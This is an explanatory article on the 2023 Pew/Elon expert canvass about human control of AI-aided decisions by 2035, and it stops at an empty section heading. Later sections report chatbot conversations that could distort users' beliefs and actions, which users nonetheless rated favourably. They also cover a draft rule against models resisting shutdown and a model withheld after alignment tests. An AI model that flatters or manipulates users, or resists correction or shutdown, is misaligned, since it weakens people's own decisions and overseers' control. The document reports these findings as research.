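# The Future of Human Agency: the 2023 Pew Research Center and Elon University canvass of experts on human control of AI-aided decisions by 2035

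## The question, the people who answered and the 56–44 split

Software now helps make many everyday decisions. It picks drivers' routes, prices hotel rooms, ranks job applicants and scores loan applicants. Sometimes the system only advises a person, who then decides (decision support), and sometimes its output takes effect without anyone deciding the case (an automated decision). Writers on technology often discuss how this affects people in terms of human agency, which is roughly the ability to make one's own choices and act on them.

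In the summer of 2022, Pew Research Center, an American research organisation best known for its opinion polls, and Elon University's Imagining the Internet Center asked experts whether people would easily control most technology-aided decisions in their lives by 2035. *The Future of Human Agency* (Anderson and Rainie, 2023), published on 24 February 2023, reports that 56% answered no and 44% yes. This was a canvass, in which the people invited chose whether to reply, so the results represent only those who did, unlike those of a random-sample poll.

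### Who asked, and who replied

The canvass was the 15th in the "Future of the Internet" series, which Janna Anderson of Elon and Lee Rainie of Pew had led since 2004. Elon's Imagining the Digital Future Center, which took that name in 2024, traces the series to an interest in old forecasts. The MIT researcher Ithiel de Sola Pool had looked back at early predictions about the telephone, and in 2003 Pew paid for Anderson to do something similar for the internet. She gathered more than 4,200 predictions made in public between 1990 and 1995. The futurist Bruce Sterling then encouraged Rainie to start asking experts for new ones. *The Future of Human Agency* (2023), Elon University's edition of the report, warns that the numbers alone "do not tell the story" and explains that the organisers asked the question to draw out written comments.

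For this round, Pew and Elon emailed more than 10,000 people, including participants from earlier canvasses, some of the forecasters of the early 1990s, and a broad mix of officials, engineers, executives, academics, graduate students and campaigners. The web form was open from 29 June to 8 August 2022, though Elon University's news release, *Imagining the Internet Center/Pew Research report*, gives the dates as 28 June to 22 August. Invitees could share the link with anyone they thought would be interested, and 540 people responded.

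The methods page of Pew Research Center's *The Future of Human Agency* gives some details about the respondents, based on what they chose to disclose. About 73% lived in North America. Of the 321 who answered a question about sex, 75% were men and 24% women. Of the 342 who named a main area of interest, 37% were professors or teachers, 15% research scientists, 15% futurists or consultants, 9% advocates or activists, 5% entrepreneurs or business leaders and 4% pioneers of the internet. Technology developers and administrators made up 7%, or about 24 people. Some of the professors also build systems, but a question about how companies will design their products went largely to people who study or comment on those products.

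### What the percentages can bear

Pew Research Center describes the 540 on the same page both as people who responded to "at least one question" and as respondents to the yes/no question. If all 540 answered yes or no, roughly 302 said no and 238 said yes, and 32 people switching from no to yes would have produced a tie. If some skipped the question, the counts are smaller, and Pew does not publish them. Only 342 people explained their answer in writing, so as many as 198, more than a third, answered yes or no without giving a reason.

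The response rate was at most 5.4%, and probably lower, since more than 10,000 invitations went out and some of the 540 respondents may have received the link from a friend. The 56–44 split has no valid margin of error, because calculating one requires knowing each person's chance of being in the sample, and these respondents selected themselves. For a random sample of 540, the margin would be about four points.

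The split might have been very different if everyone invited had answered. If the organisers had sent exactly 10,000 invitations and all 540 respondents were on the list, 9,460 people would not have replied. The share of noes among everyone invited would be 3% if all of those people believed yes and 98% if they all believed no. Neither extreme is likely, but narrowing the range requires a guess about what the non-respondents believed. Either people who worry about AI or people who work on it may have been more likely to respond.

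The organisers also did not ask for probabilities, so someone who thought the odds were 51 to 49 counted the same as someone who was certain. If all 302 No respondents had put the chance of easy control at 45%, and all 238 Yes respondents had put it at 90%, the average expectation would have been a 65% chance of yes, even though most of the group answered No. There is no evidence that opinions were distributed this way, but the published figures do not rule it out.

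Anderson and Rainie also give no counts for the written comments, which they sort into six themes, three for each side. The closest they come is saying that the "largest share" of participants pointed to the powerful interests that run the technology.

### From "most" to "key"

Respondents had to choose yes or no on whether, by 2035, "smart machines, bots and systems powered by artificial intelligence" would "be designed to allow humans to easily be in control". The control had to extend to "most tech-aided decision-making that is relevant to their lives". An open question came next: why would humans, or would they not, be in control of "important decision-making" in 2035? Respondents could also take up any of four further points:

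- what the relationship between people and machines would look like;
- which key decisions would be mostly automated;
- which key decisions ought to require direct human input;
- how the spread of automated decisions might change society.

So "most" had already turned into "important" and "key" between one item and the next. In the subtitle of the report Anderson and Rainie write of "essential" decision-making, and in the titles of the two chapters that sort the comments they write "key". The difference is a real one, because "most" is a matter of counting and "key" a matter of weight. Erhardt Graeff, a researcher at Olin College of Engineering, expected machines to make the vast majority of decisions while people kept a critical role in the most important ones. Measured against the question on the form, that forecast points to no. Measured against the chapter titles, it points to yes. (Anderson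 and Rainie do not publish how he voted.)

The introductions to those chapters make a further change by describing the two camps as differing over whether individuals' control will be "improved" by 2035. This adds a comparison with 2022 that the original question lacked. Someone who believes that people already control most such decisions, and will continue to, would answer yes to the original question but no to whether control will have improved. The answers would be reversed for someone who expects control to rise from almost nothing to a little.

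On its methods page, Pew Research Center reports that 56% "selected" the negative option and 44% "said they hope or expect" the positive one, although the positive option did not mention hope. If some respondents chose it to express a hope, then fewer than 44% were forecasting control, and how many fewer is unknown. Elon University's news release departs furthest from the option's wording, omitting "designed", "easily" and "most". In it, the 44% back the idea that systems "will allow humans to be in control of essential decision-making".

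Anderson and Rainie define agency as people's "right and/or ability to exercise decision-making in their best interests", including choices outside the limits that companies or governments set, and the ability to respond to the widest range of choices. This is much broader than control, since a shopper who picks freely from a retailer's menu controls the purchase but still chooses only within the retailer's limits. The definition appears in the account of the method but not in the prompt that respondents read, so they had to supply their own.

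### How respondents took the question apart

Quite a few of them noticed the difficulty. Stephen Downes, in a blog post also titled *The Future of Human Agency*, published the full reply he had sent as a digital technologies expert at the National Research Council of Canada. He divided the question into three: whether any technology could let people be in control, whether some such technology will exist, and whether most technology will be like that. He answered that the technology will exist, but that it is not at all clear people will be using it.

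Mark Crowley, a computer engineer at the University of Waterloo, similarly distinguished what science will make possible from what companies will build. He thought it entirely possible that by 2035 AI could assist decisions in most fields while leaving people meaningful input, oversight and a veto. But he was "not confident at all" that the makers of these tools, or those who pay for them, would choose that design. He also asked whether industry and government would request tools that give control to the people they serve.

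J. Nathan Matias, who leads the Citizens and Technology Lab at Cornell University, objected to the word "humans". He wrote that society will be asking "which humans are in control", whether they understand the consequences of their systems and whether anyone will hold them accountable. Brad Templeton, chair emeritus of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, answered "both" to the yes/no question. He wrote that systems do what their designers or deployers want, and that those people may have little in common with the person affected. Steven Miller, a former professor of information systems at Singapore Management University, rejected the choice because designers were already building both kinds of system at scale.

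The most useful refinement came from Peter Levine, a professor of citizenship and public affairs at Tufts University, who separated three kinds of agency:

- **Choice among available options**, as in a supermarket. Levine expected AI to accommodate this and even enhance it, because it is good for sales.
- **The ability to build a coherent life** on one's own considered principles. He suspected that AI would largely frustrate this if corporations and governments mostly control it.
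- **Collective agency**, the ability of groups to deliberate and then carry out what they decide. AI could help voluntary groups, in his view, but it tends to make decisions opaque, and people cannot easily deliberate about what they cannot see.

Levine also thought the question was too narrow because it set individuals against machines and left out the associations, companies and state agencies that stand between them. He expected AI to strengthen highly disciplined organisations and weaken more democratic ones unless people intervened.

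### One loan, several answers

An invented case shows why these distinctions matter. A woman applies online for a loan to cover a year of retraining. The lender's scoring system rejects her application within seconds, and no employee looks at the file. Such cases were familiar by 2022. Aram Sinnreich, a communication scholar at American University, named loan approval among the decisions that institutions had already handed to black-box systems, whose reasons the people affected cannot see or follow.

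A lender could certainly build a system that gave the applicant some control. It could show her the reasons for the decision, tell her which change in her finances would reverse it, and send an appeal to a member of staff. At least one lender will almost surely have done so by 2035. Whether most will depends on what they stand to gain and what the law requires of them, and the general doubts of Downes and Crowley suggest that most won't.

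Even the helpful lender may not be offering control. Andrew Nachison of the National Community Reinvestment Coalition thought regulation might give people more insight into mortgage and insurance decisions, but no agency over them. Downes goes further. If a credit agency refuses a purchase, he sees no reason to think that a human could, or even should, override the refusal. He contrasts this with a home thermostat that sets the temperature from the resident's health, the weather and the price of energy. Most residents would expect to be able to overrule it. The canvass question's phrase "relevant to their lives" covers both a resident's own decision about temperature and someone else's decision about a loan applicant.

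On Matias's reading, humans are firmly in control of the loan because managers chose the cut-off score. By Levine's distinctions, the applicant does well as a shopper, since a comparison site can show her a dozen offers in a minute. But she does badly as someone trying to change the course of her life if the system marks her down for the gap in earnings that retraining brings. She and her neighbours also can't see the rule they would need to debate who deserves credit.

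The answer also depends on whether the wording is "most" decisions or "key" decisions. Under "most", the loan refusal is one of thousands of decisions in her year, along with routes, search results and playlists. If she can easily control nearly all the others, the answer is yes. Under "key", the loan may be the only decision that year that matters, so the answer could be no.

Respondents could interpret the question differently, so two who expected the same future in 2035 could have given opposite answers, and two who expected quite different futures could have given the same one. The 56–44 split therefore reflects disagreement about both the future and the question, and the published figures can't be used to separate the two.

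### A late answer from ChatGPT

The experts also replied before most people had used a chatbot like today's. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, which by the report's dates was more than three months after the form closed. Elon University notes that many respondents nonetheless assumed that generative systems would be well embedded in daily life within a decade.

On 1 February 2023 Anderson and Rainie put the question to ChatGPT and asked for three conversational paragraphs with examples. The output began with a yes and rated easy control "highly likely". It cited adjustable privacy settings, explanations, human overrides and the example of voice assistants, then added that some industries might prefer autonomous systems for efficiency or safety. One response to one prompt has little value as a forecast. Its reasoning also slips from the claim that developers should prioritize user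 control to the claim that they probably will. The phrase "hope or expect" similarly blurs the distinction between what people want to happen and what they think will happen.

### The 2014 canvass on AI, robots and jobs

The predictions for 2035 cannot be checked for years, but some earlier canvasses in the series have passed their target dates, and their predictions have not always been easy to assess. Elon University's *2005-2011 Predictions for Digital Life 2020* (2020) revisited a 2009–10 canvass in which 81% had agreed that internet use would enhance human intelligence by 2020. It described the outcome as complex and noted that intelligence has no standard definition.

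For *AI, Robotics, and the Future of Jobs* (2014), Pew Research Center and Elon University invited more than 12,000 people to answer questions between November 2013 and January 2014. They asked whether "networked, automated, artificial intelligence (AI) applications and robotic devices" would "have displaced more jobs than they have created" by 2025. Of the 1,896 people who answered, 48% (about 910) said yes and 52% (about 986) said no.

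Respondents objected to the form of this question too. John Markoff, then a science writer at the *New York Times*, complained that it left out the answer he believed in, "too hard to predict". Hal Varian, Google's chief economist, said he would answer yes if displacing jobs meant eliminating dull and unpleasant work, though he expected a shorter working week and about the same number of jobs. The question was whether more jobs would be lost than created, but Pew Research Center's write-up described the 48% as expecting machines to displace "significant numbers" of workers. Many of the 52% expected that too, but thought new work would make up for it.

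The best recent evidence favours the 52%, at least on total employment. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used payroll records from ADP to follow between 3.5 and 5 million American workers a month. They found no economy-wide displacement. Employment in their sample rose by about 6% between November 2022 and June 2026, and by about 4% in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI.

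Young workers are the exception. Among people aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the more exposed occupations and grew by about 10% in the less exposed ones. Employment in the more exposed occupations is therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the less exposed ones (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). In the data to July 2025, closer to the date in the question, the shortfall was 15%. Most of the shortfall comes from reduced hiring, with little sign that more workers are leaving. In their summary, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), the three economists write that they cannot yet say definitively whether AI is the cause. The gap shrinks when they allow for education, and some of the divergence began before generative AI was in wide use.

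This evidence is not a strict test of the 2014 predictions. The data cover one country and only firms that stayed in the sample throughout, which may overstate growth. The exposure measures concern language models and leave out robots, which were half of the 2014 question. Total employment can also rise for reasons unrelated to AI. Settling the matter would require counts of the jobs that AI and robots eliminated and the jobs they created, and payroll records contain neither. The records do count against the most pessimistic expectation among the 48%, that masses of people would be unemployable by 2025.

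## Why some respondents expected people to stay in control

Many who answered No argued that companies and governments gain little by giving people control, and that most people are happy to do without it. Anderson and Rainie sort the Yes respondents' reasons for expecting otherwise into three themes: societies learn to manage new technology, customers insist on control, and some people will have more control than others. Many of the hopeful replies also include the argument that machines lack the judgment for serious decisions, though it has no heading of its own. The chapter on these themes includes doubters too, so a hopeful remark does not mean its writer answered Yes.

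### Societies adapt to new technology

The first argument is that people have responded to harmful technologies with laws, design standards, new social norms and education, and will do so again with AI. Marc Rotenberg, who founded the Center for AI and Digital Policy, made the boldest forecast of this kind. He expected governments to pass laws within a decade on AI systems that affect fundamental rights and public safety. The laws would set high standards for human oversight, transparency and accountability, and systems that failed to meet them would "be shut down".

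The European Union's AI Act, then still a proposal, would require closer monitoring and auditing of riskier uses of AI. Adam Nagy of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center was cautiously optimistic that other jurisdictions would adopt similar rules, and he thought companies might find it easier to follow the European ones in other markets too. He also warned that a human decision-maker can end up simply approving whatever the system recommends.

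Courts could help keep people in control. Jim Fenton, a privacy and security consultant, said that when an AI system wrongly flags someone for fraud, the person struggles to appeal because the system gives no basis for its output. He expected the courts to have settled lawsuits about such practices by 2035. Liability could also discourage developers from automating decisions. In Elon University's *Anonymous Responses* (2023), an internet pioneer at a large software company said that making decisions brings liability, which most developers do not earn enough to take on and cannot insure against.

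Cathy Cavanaugh, a technology officer at the University of Florida, compared AI with restaurants and buildings, where governments check safety on the public's behalf. She expected people to have more agency in countries that treat AI the same way, because they would no longer have to understand algorithms and data risks by themselves. That is a good case for protection, but the canvass was about control, and safety checks can make AI more trustworthy without giving people a say in what it does.

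Anthony Patt, a professor of policy at ETH Zürich, wrote that people will find a way to hold on to agency over their lives because it is essential to being satisfied with them. A reply that appears under the name of Jane Gould, founder of DearSmartphone, describes what this might look like. The writer's family decided to drive from Switzerland to England for a holiday and let the car's navigation system choose the route and the charging stops. The writer was happy with that but would not want AI to choose the destination.

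People may well adapt, but too late for the 2035 forecast. Patt himself wrote that people "eventually" come together to solve a problem, and that progress can be uneven and slow. The question allowed 13 years, and a single law can take half that long. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, and its first rules for high-risk systems will apply only from December 2027, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated in October 2026.

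Alan Inouye, who directs public policy at the American Library Association, expected the law to keep lagging behind technology for another decade or two, possibly by more than before, because political polarisation makes new laws harder to pass. He allowed for an exception if "something really bad" became widely known. Wendell Wallach, a bioethicist at the Carnegie Council, also thought a disaster would probably have to come first. A senior research scientist at Google predicted a few disasters with autonomous systems, followed by bans. If they are right, the timing of the laws depends on when accidents happen, which nobody can forecast.

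History doesn't clearly favour the optimists either. Roger Moore, who studies speech technology at the University of Sheffield, based his forecast on the history of automation and concluded that people have been losing control since the Industrial Revolution. Few can now mend a watch or fix a car engine. Anderson and Rainie summarise the optimists' theme as the view that human tools have "always worked out to benefit most people most of the time". Even if that is true, Moore could also be right, since a technology can make most people better off while leaving them less able to control it, and the canvass asked about control.

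### Customers demand control

Robert Atkinson, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, made a market argument that does not depend on new laws. He reasoned that a company cannot sell a system that fails to improve people's lives, because people will not use it. He expected automated decisions to be more accurate and timely than human ones on average, and people to be able to override them in most cases.

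Geoff Livingston, a marketing executive at Evalueserve, argued that if a company imposes automated decisions on its customers and the experience is poor, they will leave for a competitor with a friendlier system. He expected companies to do well by letting customers opt in and later opt out, and thought that offering more manual control might increase revenue. If customers will pay for control, companies do have something to gain by offering it, contrary to what many No respondents argued.

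An anonymous telecommunications policy expert offered cars as evidence. Most cars in the United States have automatic transmissions, but many have an override that gives the driver manual or semi-manual control. Drivers can often turn off stability assist as well. The expert took the transmission override as a sign that buyers value being able to overrule an automated function.

The same reply lists controls that drivers have lost. They usually can't switch off anti-lock brakes, and computers that manage fuel injection have replaced the manual choke. Presumably few drivers mind. The expert expected full automation of decisions that require rapid action, are boring, or are hard to make well. So if the market argument is right, people will keep the control they want enough to pay for, though how much control that will be is an open question.

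Cars are also an unusually favourable case. Inouye, despite his general pessimism, expected drivers to keep considerable control because people firmly expect to control their vehicles, regulators already oversee vehicle safety, and a carmaker that gets the controls wrong can lose a lot of money and its reputation. These reasons don't apply to many other products.

Satellite navigation is a harder case for the optimists. Peter Rothman, who lectures on futurology at the University of California, Santa Cruz, argued that it impairs people's natural ability to find their way. He argued that a better design could avoid this, but that no such product exists because users are satisfied with the current ones. If people don't notice that they are losing this ability, they won't look for a product that preserves it.

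An experiment supports Rothman's view that a better design is possible. In *Rethinking GPS navigation*, Clemenson, Maselli and colleagues (2021) sent 53 Microsoft employees and interns to find five places on the company's campus. Some followed spoken turn-by-turn directions. The others chose their own path, guided by an app that played a continuous sound that seemed to come from the direction of the destination. The researchers tested what participants had learned by asking them to point towards the five places and mark them on a plain map, and concluded that those who navigated by the sound formed more accurate mental maps.

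Users may be less satisfied than Rothman thought, at least when walking. For *Evaluating route preview as an alternative to turn-by-turn navigation in pedestrian mobility*, Savino, de Bellis and colleagues (2026) surveyed 222 people and found that 44% preferred to see the route on a map without step-by-step instructions. In familiar places, 76% did. Their field study of 195 people found no significant difference between the two modes in navigation errors, glances at the phone or spatial learning. This does not contradict the Microsoft experiment, because neither group in that experiment could see a map.

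Google Maps and Apple Maps let walkers use a plain route instead of turn-by-turn directions, much as the market argument predicts. But turn-by-turn is the default, and the plain route lacks basic features such as an arrival time that updates along the way. The companies have put their effort into turn-by-turn despite the demand for the plain route.

The market argument is much weaker when the person affected by a decision is not the customer. Besides credit, Downes listed insurance rates, criminal trials, job applications and taxation among the decisions that third parties make about people. Suppose a court buys software that scores how likely defendants are to miss their trials, and judges use the scores to decide on bail. The court is the customer, so the vendor has a good reason to let judges overrule the scores if they want to. Defendants have no such influence and can't take their cases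 to a competing court.

Hiring is similar. A rejected applicant can apply elsewhere, but the employer chooses the software. Competition among vendors may well lead to a human in the loop, meaning someone who can stop the system's action, but that person will be a recruiter, not the applicant. Atkinson's point about accuracy is also less convincing here, because an employer learns how well the people it hired perform but not how those it rejected would have performed. The software could reject good applicants for years without the employer noticing or the vendor losing a sale.

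The market argument could still support a yes to a question about "most" decisions. Downes thought most decisions made by technology would be like his thermostat example, and he expected people to make the final choice of groceries, clothes, holidays and videos. But he cautioned that vendors would increasingly decide what people can choose from. One of his examples was a BMW driver who wants heated seats and can get them only through an annual subscription.

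### More control for some, less for others

Many Yes respondents predicted mixed outcomes. Cindy Cohn, executive director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, expected people with more power in society to have more control. Some would control the important decisions in their own lives, while marginalised people would have little control over machine decisions about public support, health care, food, energy, water and law enforcement.

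Templeton, who answered "both", pointed out that people already encounter systems they cannot influence, even ones made up of other people. Companies give customer-service agents orders and sometimes scripts, which is why callers ask for a supervisor. He expected AI to replace the agents once it is capable and cheap enough. A caller who could not persuade an agent to depart from the script would then be no better or worse off with a machine.

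Jill Walker Rettberg, a professor of digital culture at the University of Bergen, thought that how much agency people have would depend entirely on context. Her example was surveillance cameras in grocery shops, which serve people differently in different places. In Norwegian and Swedish villages, cameras allow small family-owned shops to stay open without staff, while a remote team answers customers' calls. In the United States, she wrote, Amazon Fresh shops have hundreds of cameras as well as a full staff, and the only benefit to customers is that they don't have to check out manually.

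Miller expected a growing struggle between organisations that use AI to exploit human limitations and those that sincerely try to give people control. He saw promise in the growing interest in "human-centered AI", which means designing systems around the people who use them. But he wrote that no one knows how the struggle will turn out.

These forecasts are plausible, but they don't establish that the answer is yes. Suppose everyone faces the same number of tech-aided decisions, and two-thirds of people control 80% of theirs while the other third control 30%. Overall, people control about 63% of the decisions, so the answer is yes. If only one-third control 80% and the rest control 30%, the figure is about 47% and the answer is no. Cohn and Miller did not estimate the proportions, and either case fits what they wrote. People who expect inequality can therefore answer No, and Anderson and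 Rainie found "quite a few" No respondents who also expected broad inequalities to continue.

### Machines lack judgment

The remaining argument is that AI will not have enough judgment by 2035 to make consequential decisions. On this view, the people who build and use AI know its limits, so they will let it advise on such decisions but leave the final choice to a person.

Jon Lebkowsky, a digital strategist at Polycot Associates, doubted that anyone knows everything that goes into good judgment, and he expected AI always to have trouble with tone, nuance and priorities. He thought anyone able to develop AI algorithms would also understand how hard human judgment is to replace. So he expected people to automate some commercial choices but not to hand over decisions about life and health entirely. He warned of disaster if they automated the wrong decisions.

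Melissa Michelson, a political scientist at Menlo College, said that people are hard to predict. They behave inconsistently, and they confuse the systems that track them, for example by logging in with someone else's account or doing things offline. She expected automation to spread through routine activities while complex ones still required human input. She also wanted people to supervise the systems because programmers build racial bias into them.

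The argument depends on an assumption about what AI will be able to do, which rapid progress since 2022 has made less certain. Even so, not all respondents who shared that assumption reached the same conclusion. Wallach doubted that AI would be intelligent enough to make critical decisions by 2035, but he still expected human agency to shrink. In his view, people may hand decisions to machines that are not good enough to make them, because hype about AI and about people's flaws as decision-makers will influence designers until the law holds companies fully responsible for the harm their systems cause.

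The optimists also disagreed about how good the machines would be. Atkinson was reassured because he expected automated decisions to be better than human ones, while Lebkowsky was reassured because he expected AI to fall short of human judgment. Both could be right if they had different kinds of decisions in mind. But if AI comes to match people on consequential decisions too, Lebkowsky's reason for leaving those to people disappears, and Atkinson's reason for using the machines becomes stronger.

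Some respondents gave reasons that would hold even if machines did the job well. Jenny Davis, a sociologist at the Australian National University, expected people to keep making decisions because the public and the high-status professionals who now make them would resist the change. She predicted driverless vehicles and heavy automation of consumer markets and of tasks such as sorting résumés, but continued human control of medicine, judicial sentencing and essay grading. Steven Sloman, a cognitive scientist at Brown University, argued that people would never hand over difficult, one-off decisions with great uncertainty or conflicting values, such as whether to go to war. He argued that doing so would make the decisions harder to justify and put the people responsible for them at risk.

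But Davis and Sloman differed on which decisions AI could take over. Sloman thought it could take over routine ones, such as deciding whether a certain type of medical image shows a tumour. He also guessed that public schools would rely on automatic grading to cope with demand, while expensive private schools would not. Professional resistance may therefore protect human decisions best where someone can afford to pay for them. It also keeps the doctor or judge in control rather than giving control to the patient or defendant.

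In an anonymous reply on Elon University's page, a public policy professional at a global AI initiative considers what would happen if people kept the right to decide but machines became very good at advising them. The writer compares this to a hospital visit, where the patient makes the final choice but the doctors generate the options, and the patient may have to pay for any treatment that is not on the list. People with powerful AI advisers might similarly lose insurance cover if they rejected a recommendation, or take on all the liability if they chose to drive themselves. Most would probably follow the advice anyway because it was usually right. The writer concludes that people would still be in control, but that their control would be worth much less.

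## Four points that divide the two sides, and the evidence on each

Respondents disagreed about whether companies would build human control into their products, whether people would use that control, whether the law would require it, and whether machines would stay too limited to take over. Evidence from 2025 and 2026 bears on all four points, but much of it concerns chatbots and software agents. It is therefore a better guide to the tools people choose for themselves than to systems used to make decisions about them, such as those that score loan applications.

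### Do builders design for user control?

Christopher Savage, a specialist in legal and regulatory issues, accepted that a well-made AI system could help people decide in their own best interest. But he suspected that most systems would come from organisations with an interest in steering those decisions. The optimists expected customers to reward companies that offered them control.

Some large developers now side with the optimists, at least in their published policies. In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave, around five values, including human agency. OpenAI says it did so because models now take more consequential actions and need good judgment when their instructions don't cover a situation (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core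 Values* (2026) summarises facilitating agency as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

The new text also covers what a model should do when it thinks a user is making a mistake. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage about someone who might later regret sending an angry email. The model can raise that possibility and help the person reflect, but it should not treat its guess about what they will eventually decide as a decision they have already made.

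Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that most of the rules are defaults, which both users and developers can change. A developer here is a company that builds its own product on OpenAI's model. If a lender built a chatbot this way, its instructions would generally rank above those of the loan applicant using it, so Savage's worry about who deploys the system still applies.

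Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its own models in September 2026 but had not yet used it in training. The code's overriding aim is that humans keep meaningful control over AI. A revised version is due at the end of the year and will guide models from 2027, according to Woollacott's *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development* (2026). The draft would require models never to resist correction or shutdown, according to the Reuters story *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (BNN Bloomberg, 2026). This rule protects the people running a system. Microsoft asked for public comment on whether the AI should respect a user's boundaries, among other open questions.

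Models' measured behaviour has been much less consistent than these policies. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 language models on six behaviours that the researchers regarded as supporting agency, including asking clarifying questions, correcting misinformation and leaving important decisions to the user. For each behaviour, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 wrote 3,000 messages from imaginary users, and the researchers narrowed these down to 500 varied ones. Another OpenAI model, o3, scored every reply out of ten, deducting points for listed faults.

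The test closest to the canvass question involved major life decisions, such as whether to quit a job. The imaginary user asked the model to decide, promised to act on the answer, and gave a reason for handing the decision over, such as stress. Typically a model expressed some hesitation and then recommended a course of action. On average the models earned 39% of the available points. Anthropic's models averaged 60%, Google's 43%, Meta's 30%, OpenAI's 26% and xAI's 18%. Scores also varied widely within a single company. OpenAI released o3 and GPT-4.1 in the same week of April 2025, and they scored 49% and 4%.

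Newer models did not reliably do better. Twelve older models scored under 10% for asking clarifying questions, while four of the latest scored between 62% and 81%. But on a test of whether models refuse to act in roles such as a user's boyfriend or financial adviser, Anthropic's scores fell from around 90% for its Claude 3.5 models to between 12% and 24% for Claude 4. Anthropic's models had the best results overall but the worst on respecting unusual values, such as a user caring more about palindromes than money.

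How much of this amounts to control is debatable. xAI's models may have scored poorly on life decisions because they tend to do as users ask, and someone who asks for a decision and gets one could feel entirely in charge. People also disagree about what a good reply looks like. Sturgeon and colleagues measured agreement on a sample of 900 replies rated by 468 people, using a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. An individual's ratings scored only 0.32 against the average of the other raters, while o3's scored 0.58 against the human average.

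The o3 model also marked its own replies, though the ranking of models changed little when three other models did the marking. A bigger limitation is that each test was a single message, whereas people often make important decisions over many conversations. The tests also predate both companies' new policies, so they can't show whether the policies work. OpenAI admits that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Model Spec.

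A yearly test of the most widely used products would nearly settle this point. Testers could attempt the same everyday decisions with each product and count how many they could understand, change and reverse without expert help. If they can do so for most of the decisions in 2035, the optimists will have been right about design.

Few respondents considered that AI developers might struggle to control their own systems. But in September 2026, OpenAI shelved its GPT-6.1 Astra model after it fell short in alignment tests, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Two months later, OpenAI's leaders argued in *People must remain in control of the future* for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

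### Do people use the control they have?

Paul Jones, an emeritus professor of information science at the University of North Carolina, compared modern search engines with the databases of the 1990s, which people learned to query carefully. He wrote that users can still override a search engine's defaults but mostly won't. Heather Roff of the Brookings Institution thought people become lazy about monitoring technology and trust it too much. Jeremy Foote, who studies online communities, instead found it hard to imagine people simply giving up their agency and expected them to find new ways of expressing it.

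In June 2025, Pew Research Center surveyed 5,023 U.S. adults for *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025), this time using a random sample. About six in ten wanted more control over how AI is used in their lives, and roughly three-quarters were willing to let AI help them at least a little with day-to-day activities. The two answers are compatible, but the survey did not measure what people do once they have a setting to change.

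Some evidence on that comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which normally asks for permission before certain actions, such as changing files, unless users choose to approve everything automatically. Anthropic reported in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) that new users did so in about 20% of sessions and experienced users in more than 40%. This seems at first to support Jones, since people gave up a control that they already had and would only have needed to spend more time to keep.

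But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newcomers. They seem to have switched from approving each step to watching for trouble, which is closer to what Foote expected and may be a sensible way to supervise a fast agent. However, people who trusted the agent from the start may have been more likely to keep using it, in which case experience did not cause all of the change. Programmers are also unusually well placed to notice a mistake, because they can read the code and run it.

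Conversations about personal matters offer fewer such checks. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues used an automated classifier to search about 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude chatbot for signs that an exchange could distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. Examples include the chatbot confirming a conspiracy theory or writing a message to a partner that the user sends unchanged. The researchers found severe potential to distort beliefs in about one conversation in 1,300, value judgments in one in 2,100 and actions in one in 6,000.

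Those rates are low, but a million conversations would include about 770 of the first kind. Users also tended to rate the potentially disempowering conversations more favourably than others. This counts against the market argument, because a company that trains its chatbot to please customers could weaken their control without losing their business. However, the researchers assessed the potential for disempowerment from the text alone and could seldom see what users did afterwards.

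Researchers could test whether people use their control by planting mistakes. With participants' consent, a navigation app, a shopping assistant and a health chatbot could each occasionally give bad but not dangerous advice over several months. If most people caught and overruled most of it, Jones and Roff would be wrong. If people caught it only when the product prompted them to check, product design would matter more than users' attitudes.

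### Does the law require it?

Marc Rotenberg's forecast of laws with high standards for human oversight has partly come true. The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024. Article 14 requires the makers of high-risk systems, which include many used for hiring and credit scoring, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, guard against trusting it too much, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Organisations that use such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

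The first of these duties was due to start in August 2026 but now starts in December 2027, so Alan Inouye's expectation that the law will continue to lag looks sound too. EU data-protection law already offers some protection. Since 2018, it has given people a right to human intervention in certain fully automated decisions that seriously affect them.

If the woman whose loan application failed within seconds lived in the EU, the AI Act would require the lender to have someone able to overrule the scoring system. The Act would also let her ask for an explanation of the system's role in the decision, but she could not overrule the system herself.

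California gives more rights to the person affected. In September 2025, its privacy agency completed regulations on technology that replaces, or substantially replaces, human decision-making in significant decisions about lending, housing, education, employment and health care. Businesses already using such technology have until 1 January 2027 to comply. Under the rules, businesses must tell people about the technology before using it, explain on request how it reached a decision, and in many cases let people opt out. A business can often avoid offering the opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human reviewer with the authority to change the decision.

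A business can also stay outside these rules by having a person make the decision. That person must know how to interpret the system's output, consider other relevant information and have the power to decide differently. These requirements formally rule out the rubber stamp that Adam Nagy warned about, but an inspector would have to work out whether an employee who agrees with the software 98% of the time is reviewing its output or merely accepting it. The loan applicant might not benefit anyway, because California's privacy law exempts much of the personal information that lenders handle under a federal financial privacy law.

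How often these laws change a decision will show whether they give people control. Once both sets of rules are in force, regulators could publish how many people contested an automated decision, how many reached a human reviewer and how many got a different result. They could also report how many systems they had ordered off the market for poor oversight. A decade without such an order would be strong evidence against Rotenberg's forecast.

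### Do machines' limits keep people in charge?

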